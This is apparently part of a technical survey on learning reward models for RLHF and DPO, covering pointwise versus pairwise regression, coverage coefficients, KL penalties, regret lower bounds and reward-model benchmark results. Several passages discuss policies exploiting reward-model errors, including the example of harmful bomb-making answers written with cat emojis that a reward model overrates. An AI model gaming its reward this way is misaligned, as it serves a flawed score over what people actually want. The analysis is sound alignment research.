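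Either $\alpha_0$ or $\alpha_c$ can be the smaller constant. Suppose a response has a feature value of 2 with probability 0.01 and 1 otherwise. Pointwise regression learns about the weight from every response, and $\alpha_0$ is about 2. Pairwise regression learns only from pairs in which the two values differ, about 2% of all pairs, and $\alpha_c$ is about 7. This makes the last term of the bound 13 times larger for pairwise regression. In another example, a feature depends only on the prompt and is rarely active, and $\alpha_0$ is about 7 while $\alpha_c$ is about 1.4.

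### Simulations and language-model responses

Lee and colleagues simulated this tradeoff with 200 prompts and eight scored responses for each. Responses fall into two groups, and the true reward differs only between the groups. On each prompt, the data favour one group and include a response from the other with probability $q$. The root-mean-square size is $\beta$ for the offset $b^*$ and 1 for the true reward without the offset. The table gives the regret of pointwise regression minus that of pairwise regression, so a positive number means pairwise regression had lower regret.

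| $q$ | $\beta = 0$ | $\beta = 0.25$ | $\beta = 0.5$ | $\beta = 1$ | $\beta = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.839 | −0.833 | −0.815 | −0.747 | −0.569 |
| 0.02 | −0.004 | 0.001 | 0.019 | 0.081 | 0.249 |
| 0.2 | 0.000 | 0.002 | 0.009 | 0.034 | 0.125 |
| 0.5 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.001 | 0.005 |

Without an offset, pointwise regression is slightly better because it can also use the level of the scores. With a moderate offset, it is worse. In the first row, coverage fails because no prompt has responses from both groups, so score differences within a prompt can't be used to tell which group is better. Pointwise regression can still infer this by comparing scores across prompts.

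A developer can choose between the two losses, or a mixture of them, by cross-validation on reward differences. In the simulation, cross-validation performed nearly as well as the better method in every row except the first, where the held-out differences also lack the necessary information.

A second experiment used 1,000 prompts from seven public datasets, covering chat, mathematics, programming and summarization. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small language model, generated 1,000 responses to each prompt, and three existing reward models scored them. The researchers fitted linear models on the generator's 3,072-feature internal representation of each response, using 800 prompts for training. For each of the other 200 prompts, they selected the response with the highest predicted score. Regret is the score of the best available response minus that of the selected one, averaged over five random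 splits.

Pairwise regression had lower regret for all three reward models once each training prompt had at least 64 scored responses. The table shows the reduction at 512 responses per prompt.

| Reward model that supplied the scores | Reduction in regret |
|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Llama 3.1 8B | 9.7% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen3 8B | 13.0% |
| ArmoRM, Llama 3 8B | 24.0% |

The results fit the prediction that removing prompt offsets helps more once there is enough data to control the variance. They are weaker evidence about shifts in the response distribution, because the same language model generated the training and test responses. A linear model with prompt offsets is also unlikely to represent these scores exactly, so some of the remaining regret may come from errors that differencing does not remove.

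### From prediction error to regret

Removing $\varepsilon_\mu$ from the prediction bound does not remove the coverage coefficient from the regret bound. Lee and colleagues convert the centred error $e_c$ into regret for two kinds of policy. The greedy policy picks the response with the highest fitted reward, and its regret is at most

$$2\sqrt{C_{\mathcal{F}} - 1}\;e_c, \qquad C_{\mathcal{F}} = E_x\left[\max_{a \in \mathcal{A}_{\mathcal{F}}(x)} \frac{1}{\mu(a \mid x)}\right],$$

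where $\mathcal{A}_{\mathcal{F}}(x)$ contains every response that some function in the class ranks first. This is uniform coverage, restricted to policies that the class can produce. The 1 under the root comes from centring, since a policy that matches the data has no centred error on average.

The pessimistic policy maximizes

$$E_\pi[\hat f] - e_c\sqrt{C^\pi - 1}$$

and has regret of at most $2\sqrt{C^{\pi^*} - 1}\;e_c$, which involves only the comparator's coverage. The penalty is an upper limit on how much the fitted reward can overrate $\pi$ relative to the data. Like a χ² penalty, it also protects against errors that all rewards in the class share.

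The fitted model gives A a reward of 0.8 and B a reward of 1, but B makes up 1% of the data and is really worth 0. Here $e_c$ is just under 0.1. The penalized score is 0.79 for A and 0.01 for B, so the policy correctly picks A, whereas pessimism over the rewards in the confidence set picks B.

The developer has to know $e_c$, or an upper bound on it, and the probabilities of responses under the data distribution. In this example, the policy switches to B if the allowance for error is below about 0.02. Pointwise regression therefore needs a bound on the approximation error in advance. For pairwise regression, the allowance can cover estimation error alone, provided the true reward equals a member of the class plus a prompt offset.

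### Errors that depend on the response

Differencing cannot correct a model that overvalues long responses or misses a factual error in a fluent answer, because these mistakes change the gap in predicted reward between two responses to the same prompt. In the example with A and B, pairwise regression on numerical scores and maximum likelihood both give the same wrong gap of 0.2 in favour of B. The Bradley-Terry likelihood depends only on the difference between two rewards, so errors shared by both responses already cancel in reward models trained on human comparisons. The approximation error that remains in these models is the part that differencing cannot remove.

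For errors of this kind, Lee and colleagues prove a lower bound that applies to every learner, including one that doesn't restrict itself to functions in the class. They drop the assumption about $r^*$ and fix the approximation error $\varepsilon_\mu$. The uniform coefficient is $C$, and the comparator's coefficient is at most $C$. If the dataset is large enough relative to $C$ and $\varepsilon_\mu$ is small enough, every learner has an expected regret on some problem of at least

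$$\frac{1}{48}\left(\sqrt{C}\,\varepsilon_\mu + R_{\max}\sqrt{\frac{C\log_2|\mathcal{F}|}{N}}\right).$$

On some problem, the regret also reaches half this amount with probability at least 1/8. Up to constants, the bound matches what pessimism with pointwise regression achieves when the number of responses per prompt is bounded. It extends the earlier lower bound for imperfect reward models, which concerned a developer who had the finished model but not the data behind it.

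The construction places small reward differences on responses that are rare in the data. In an example with $C = 50$, $\varepsilon_\mu = 0.01$, rewards between 0 and 1, and a million scores, half of the data concern 4,300 prompts on which every function in the class rates two responses equally. One of the two is rare, and its true reward is 0.1 higher or lower than the other's, depending on the prompt. The rare response makes up 2% of each prompt's data, so it has only two or three scores per prompt, each either 0 or 1. The learner can do little better than guess, and guessing picks the worse response on about half of these prompts. The average loss over all prompts is 0.025.

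The construction adds prompts as the dataset grows, because with a fixed set of prompts, more data would eventually reveal the better response. The theorem therefore doesn't imply a permanent loss on any single problem. It also doesn't show that the bound is reached when the comparator's coverage is exactly $C$ and uniform coverage is far worse.

The lower bound is compatible with disagreement-based regression because the two results use different norms. In the construction, the worst-case error is $\varepsilon_\infty = \sqrt{2C}\,\varepsilon_\mu$, which is 0.1 in the numerical example. The unavoidable regret is therefore on the order of $\varepsilon_\infty$, with no further multiplier. An estimator can avoid amplifying the worst-case error, but it cannot make $\varepsilon_\infty$ as small as $\varepsilon_\mu$ when the class is wrong mainly on rare responses.

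## Reward models trained on narrow preference data

Errors that depend on the response are easy to miss when the comparisons are narrow. If the dataset contains few types of prompt, the coverage coefficient includes the shift in prompts as well as the shift in responses. If all the responses come from one language model, the coefficient grows as the trained policy moves away from that model. If every answer has the same style, the comparisons provide no information about how style affects the reward. For a linear reward class with a feature for style, the feature coverage coefficient of a policy that changes the style is then infinite.

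### The size of the coefficient for text

Suppose the data distribution chooses evenly between two words at each position, and the policy picks one of them 61% of the time. The policy's average density ratio for each choice is 1.05. If the choices are independent, the ratios multiply, so a 200-token response has $C^\pi = 1.05^{200}$, or about 17,000. The reward error can grow by a factor of the square root of this, about 130, so a reward model with a root-mean-square error of 0.01 under the data could be wrong under the policy by the full range of a reward between 0 and 1.

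Developers usually monitor the KL divergence instead. By Jensen's inequality, it gives a lower limit on the coefficient:

$$C^\pi = E_\pi\!\left[\exp\!\left(\log\frac{\pi}{\mu}\right)\right] \;\ge\; \exp\!\left(E_\pi\!\left[\log\frac{\pi}{\mu}\right]\right) = e^{\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\mu)}.$$

A policy 10 nats from the data therefore has a $C^\pi$ of at least 22,000 and a $\sqrt{C^\pi}$ of at least 148. $C^\pi$ equals its lower bound when the density ratio is the same for every response the policy gives. This happens, for example, when the policy gives only responses from a subset making up 1/22,000 of the data, in their original proportions.

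A limit on KL divergence does not cap $C^\pi$. In the 200-token example, the divergence is only about 5 nats, and $e^5$ is about 150, far below the example's $C^\pi$ of 17,000. The gap can be much larger. Suppose a policy follows the data distribution 99% of the time and otherwise writes one particular 50-token text, whose probability under the data is $e^{-100}$ (about 14% per token). The divergence is less than 1 nat, but $C^\pi$ exceeds $10^{39}$.

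The bound greatly overstates the possible loss in this case, because a policy can lose at most 1% of the reward range through a response it gives 1% of the time. A KL limit restricts how often a policy gives rare responses. If a set of responses makes up a share $p$ of the data, a policy with KL divergence $K$ from the data gives them at most $(K + \log 2)/\log(1/p)$ of the time. For a set that makes up one millionth of the data, this limit is 12% at 1 nat and 77% at 10 nats.

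### KL penalties in RLHF and DPO

In 2024, *The Importance of Online Data* used coverage to explain why RLHF often outperformed DPO on the same comparisons. RLHF samples responses from the current policy during training, so it can apply the KL penalty to them. If fitted rewards lie between $-R'$ and $R'$, the trained policy's KL divergence from the reference is at most $2R'/\beta$. The data then need to cover only policies within that bound, a condition the paper calls local coverage. Coverage must still hold uniformly over this set of policies, which can be large. For $R' = 1$ and $\beta = 0.05$, the set includes every policy within 40 nats of the reference.

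DPO applies its penalty only to responses in the dataset. Suppose there are three possible responses, and the reference policy never gives the third. DPO's implied rewards for the first two are both too low by 0.01. The gap between them is still right, so the policy fits the comparisons perfectly. But with $\beta = 0.1$, the probabilities of these two responses add up to only $e^{-0.1}$, and the remaining probability, about 10%, goes to the third response. Because the reference never gives that response, the policy's divergence from the reference is infinite. More comparisons between the first two responses would not reveal the problem, because it comes from the data's missing coverage of the third.

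The paper's regret bounds multiply the root-mean-square reward error by the largest density ratio rather than its square root, because the proof changes the distribution of both responses in a pair at once. Splitting the regret into one error per policy, as in the basic bound, multiplies each error by only the square root of a density ratio.

The researchers also tested HyPO, which adds a KL penalty on the policy's own samples to the DPO loss. They trained two Pythia language models to write summaries of at most 53 tokens. The last column gives the lower bound on the coverage coefficient relative to the reference policy.

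| Model size | Method | GPT-4 win rate | KL from reference (nats) | $e^{\mathrm{KL}}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion | DPO | 42.2% | 44.9 | $3 \times 10^{19}$ |
| 1.4 billion | HyPO | 46.4% | 27.1 | $6 \times 10^{11}$ |
| 2.8 billion | DPO | 44.4% | 69.0 | $9 \times 10^{29}$ |
| 2.8 billion | HyPO | 50.5% | 49.0 | $2 \times 10^{21}$ |

The policies with the smaller divergence produce better summaries, as the theory predicts. But even the smallest value of $\sqrt{C}$ in this experiment is above 700,000, so the density-ratio bound is too loose to be a useful guarantee for any of these models.

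### Coverage relative to the reward class

Actual reward models transfer better than you would expect from these numbers because they do not learn a separate reward for every text. Class-relative coverage accounts for this, so its coefficient can be far smaller than one based on density ratios.

Prompts in another language are almost absent from an English dataset, so their density ratios are enormous. Yet the survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) describes an experiment in which translating the prompts lowered a reward model's accuracy only from 72.3% to 70.3%. The reward model was built on a multilingual base model, which presumably represents a question similarly in different languages.

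*Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (Xiong, Dong and colleagues, 2023) uses a known lemma that limits how many comparisons can be novel when rewards are linear. A comparison is novel if two linear rewards can differ on it by more than their combined difference on all earlier comparisons, where the combined difference is a root sum of squares with a small regularization term. For $d$ features, with feature vectors of length at most 1 and a regularization weight of 1, at most about $3.9d$ comparisons can be novel. With 4,096 features, that is about 16,000, however many texts are possible. A dataset of ten million comparisons can still leave most of the 4,096 feature directions unexplored if all the comparisons vary the same few features.

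This argument assumes that the true reward is linear in the features. More generally, a small class-relative coefficient does not bound the residual $r^\circ - r^*$, so a guarantee can safely rely on it only if the class approximates the true reward well everywhere, including on the responses that the policy will produce. *The Importance of Online Data* gives a favourable example, with three responses whose features are $(1,0)$, $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$ and $(0,1)$. If the data compare only the second and third, a linear fit implies that the first beats the second by the same margin as the second beats the third. This extrapolation is useful if the true reward is linear, but wrong if the first response takes a good quality too far.

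### What held-out accuracy hides

Developers usually test a reward model on comparisons held out from the training dataset. These come from the same distribution $\mu$ as the training data, so the test can miss errors on responses that are rare or absent under $\mu$. For example, suppose the true reward rises by 1 for every 100 words up to 200 words, and then falls at the same rate. Every pair in the dataset has a 150-word answer and a 50-word answer, and the reward class contains only linear functions of length. Annotators prefer the longer answer in 73% of these pairs, and the fitted model predicts exactly this rate. It also predicts that a 600-word answer beats a 100-word one 99% of the time, but the true rate is 5%.

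More comparisons of the same kind don't change the slope. The next table shows the result with unlimited data when some comparisons are between 600-word and 100-word answers.

| Share of comparisons with 600-word answers | Fitted slope per 100 words | Accuracy on the original kind of pair | Predicted chance that 600 words beat 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 73% | 99% |
| 1% | 0.77 | 73% | 98% |
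| 5% | 0.20 | 73% | 73% |
| 10% | −0.02 | 27% | 47% |
| 50% | −0.41 | 27% | 11% |

Broader comparisons correct the preference for very long answers, but the linear class then ranks the original pairs wrongly. The broader data reveal an approximation error that the class already had. A class that allows a second slope above 200 words can fit both kinds of pair, but the narrow data alone cannot determine that slope. A good fit everywhere therefore requires both a richer class and broader data.

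*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the same problem for a policy that changes during training. The reward model is the best approximation in its class for the initial policy's responses. Once the policy changes, a different reward model from that class would fit better, so RLHF may not converge to the optimal policy even with unlimited comparisons and training.

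A standard remedy for such a shift is to reweight the existing comparisons towards the current policy's responses. But the weights are density ratios, which reduce the effective sample size by a factor of about $C^\pi$. With a coefficient of 17,000, a dataset of 100,000 comparisons has an effective size of about six. Reweighting also can't help with responses that the dataset lacks. Xiong and colleagues point out that, for DPO, even an infinite dataset leaves the policy unconstrained on responses that the dataset's source never produces.

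*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) reports that training raised a model's accuracy on held-out pairs of stories from 60.0% to 83.2%. The paper notes that this measures agreement with people on the source stories, not on stories a policy writes after optimization.

Collecting new comparisons from the current policy addresses the problem more directly. Xiong and colleagues describe developers who repeat RLHF roughly every week, with annotators comparing responses from the latest models. Their algorithm also chooses a second policy whose responses differ from the main policy's in the directions where the reward model is most uncertain. This broadens the data where another comparison is most informative, although their guarantee again assumes a realizable reward.

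### Low training error with high regret

Lukas Fluri, Leon Lang and colleagues (2025), in a summary of their conference paper on reward learning, ask which data distributions make a low reward error sufficient for low regret. They call a distribution safe if every reward model with an average absolute error below $\varepsilon$ leads to a policy with regret below $L$, where both quantities are fractions of their largest possible values. For a single prompt, their sufficient condition reduces to

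$$\varepsilon < \frac{L}{\sqrt2}\,\min_a \mu(a).$$

The condition is tight up to a factor of $\sqrt2$. The uniform coverage coefficient, in its density-ratio form, is the reciprocal of the smallest probability. If the rarest response has a probability of one in a million, the average error must be below about $7 \times 10^{-8}$ to guarantee a regret below 0.1.

Any distribution that gives every response some probability is safe for a small enough $\varepsilon$. More data can reduce the error to that $\varepsilon$ only if the approximation error is below $\varepsilon$.

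For a fixed $\varepsilon$, a distribution is unsafe if some bad policy uses only responses that together make up less than $\varepsilon$ of the data. The reward model can overrate all of these responses without exceeding the permitted error. Fluri and colleagues illustrate this with a chatbot that should refuse to explain how to build a bomb. The training data may include many harmful answers with low rewards, but hardly any in which a cat emoji replaces every space. A reward model can give such answers high rewards with almost no increase in its average error.

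Collecting data on that style is not enough if there are many other bad ones. If 100 bad styles don't overlap, every dataset has at least one that makes up no more than 1% of its data. Fluri and colleagues prove that no data distribution is safe when there are at least $1/\varepsilon$ non-overlapping bad policies. A KL penalty does not rule out the failure either, because their result for RLHF applies whenever each prompt has a poor response that the reference policy gives rarely enough.

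These worst-case results show that a reward model with low error and high regret exists, but not how likely training is to find it. Fluri and colleagues acknowledge that deep learning often does better than the worst case, and consider their results weak evidence that current alignment techniques are not mature enough for high-stakes use.

### Tests on other datasets and models

In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) measured how well reward models transfer between datasets. They mainly studied strong models trained on a weaker model's labels, but they also trained reference models on the original labels. The table gives the accuracy of these reference models, all based on Llama 3.1 8B, for three helpfulness datasets.

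| Trained on | HelpSteer3 test | Anthropic Helpful test | UltraFeedback test |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 79.3% | 61.0% | 73.5% |
| Anthropic Helpful | 67.8% | 72.6% | 71.5% |
| UltraFeedback | 71.3% | 64.7% | 77.3% |

Each model does best on the kind of data it was trained on. The Anthropic dataset has 6.5 times as many comparisons as HelpSteer3, but the model trained on it scores 11.5 points lower on HelpSteer3 than the model trained on HelpSteer3. The breadth of the training data or its similarity to the test data matters more here than its quantity. Across all the tests, which include harmlessness datasets and a second model family, training on a dataset other than the one being tested lowers the score by 5.2 points on average.

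The datasets differ in several ways. Preferred responses average 56 tokens in Anthropic Helpful and 389 in HelpSteer3, the prompts come from different sources, and UltraFeedback uses ratings by GPT-4 instead of people. Part of the loss may therefore come from a change in the true reward rather than from poor coverage or approximation error.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tests reward models on 1,865 prompts, mostly previously unused questions from real users, with responses from 20 language models. The reward model has to pick the one good response out of four. Leading models score at least 20 points lower than on the original RewardBench, which compares two responses at a time. The format alone could explain a drop this large, because a model that wins 90% of pairwise comparisons would beat all three bad responses only 73% of the time if the comparisons were independent.

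Across 113 reward models, scores on RewardBench 2 correlated at 0.87 with performance in best-of-16 sampling. The paper also tested 17 reward models in proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common algorithm for RLHF. Results dropped significantly if the reward model was built on a different base model from the policy, or if its training prompts differed from those used in PPO. Some of the highest-scoring reward models failed to improve the policy.

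One possible reason is that best-of-16 keeps the coefficient relative to the sampled model at or below 16, while PPO has no comparable cap. An earlier benchmark paper, *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024), found that among top models, higher RewardBench scores correlated with worse results after RLHF.

Style is another weak point. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) uses prompts that each call for one of four responses that differ in, for example, formality, detail and technical level. The best of 24 reward models picked the right response 49.3% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B scores 84.1% on RewardBench 2, which mostly uses the same one-in-four format, but only 46.6% on RMGAP. *Long-form RewardBench* (2026) similarly found that reward models with good overall results do much worse on long texts. These benchmarks did not control the models' training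 data, so they can't show whether the models lacked suitable comparisons or the ability to learn from them.

### Approximation error or missing data

The length example suggests two ways to tell these causes apart.

| Test | If the class lacks the right reward | If the data do not determine the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Add broad comparisons without changing the class | Errors move to other responses | Errors shrink, and accuracy on the old data holds up |
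| Train several models that fit the narrow data equally well | They make the same errors elsewhere | They disagree elsewhere |

By these tests, much of the evidence points to missing data. The same 8B model reaches 72.6% on Anthropic Helpful when trained on that dataset, so a limit of the model class does not explain why it reaches only 61.0% there after training on HelpSteer3. Le and colleagues also trained two models on the same weak labels for HelpSteer3, one of them with a penalty for moving far from its pretrained internal representations. Their accuracies differed by 1.9 points on HelpSteer3 (75.7% and 77.6%) but by 6.7 points on Anthropic Helpful (54.4% and 61.2%). The narrow data evidently did not determine how the models would rank other responses.

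Malik and colleagues found that one of their two training datasets helped more with safety and staying on topic, and the other with factual accuracy. Training on both gave a better average than training on either alone for every base model they tried. If approximation error were dominant, fitting both datasets should have caused a more visible trade-off.

The exception is mathematics, where the choice between the datasets had no clear effect but the base model mattered a great deal. Reward models built on Qwen 2.5 7B beat ones built on Llama models ten times larger. Approximation error would produce this pattern. But the experiment had only two data sources, and a third with better mathematical comparisons might have closed the gap.

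None of these studies measures $r^\circ - r^*$. Measuring it would require collecting enough comparisons from the policy's own distribution to make estimation error negligible, and checking whether one model can fit both those comparisons and the original ones.

### Whether practical coverage is good enough

Some researchers reply that coverage in practice is much better than worst-case theory suggests. Huang, Block and colleagues cite evidence that standard language models cover good responses well on common tasks. *The Coverage Principle* (Block and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation by showing that next-token prediction implicitly favours models that give good responses enough probability. It also shows that this coverage improves faster with data than the usual training loss does, without a spurious dependence on text length.

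Suppose a language model solves a problem 25% of the time, and the comparator follows the same model but gives only correct solutions. If the preference data come from that model, the comparator's coverage coefficient is 4, whether the solutions have 20 tokens or 2,000. The approximation error under the comparator is then at most doubled, because the bound scales with the square root of the coefficient. The coefficient may be far larger if the data compare another model's responses or answers to other kinds of questions.

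The argument provides little information about a learned policy that searches for high fitted rewards. Tests on fixed datasets don't fully settle the question, because they don't include responses chosen to exploit the reward model. The PPO results of Malik and colleagues, which do involve such a search, show that a good score on a broad benchmark does not guarantee a useful reward once the policy starts to change.

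The best counter-evidence comes from *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026), which tracked a reward model's errors on the answers of a policy, Qwen3-1.7B, during training. The tasks had an answer key that the reward model had no access to. Over 100 training steps and 25,600 answers, the average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the true accuracy, so the policy did not learn to raise its reward without giving correct answers. The reward's probabilities were also about twice as close to the observed accuracy as those of a standard judge built on the same model.

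This was a fairly mild test because the policy was small, training was short, and in 57% of the groups of eight answers, all eight were right or all eight were wrong, which gave the policy almost no signal. The average gap could also hide large errors on rare answers. Still, the experiment measures the reward error on the answers the trained policy produces, which a held-out test set can't do. For tasks without an answer key, developers can measure this only by having people judge the trained policy's responses.
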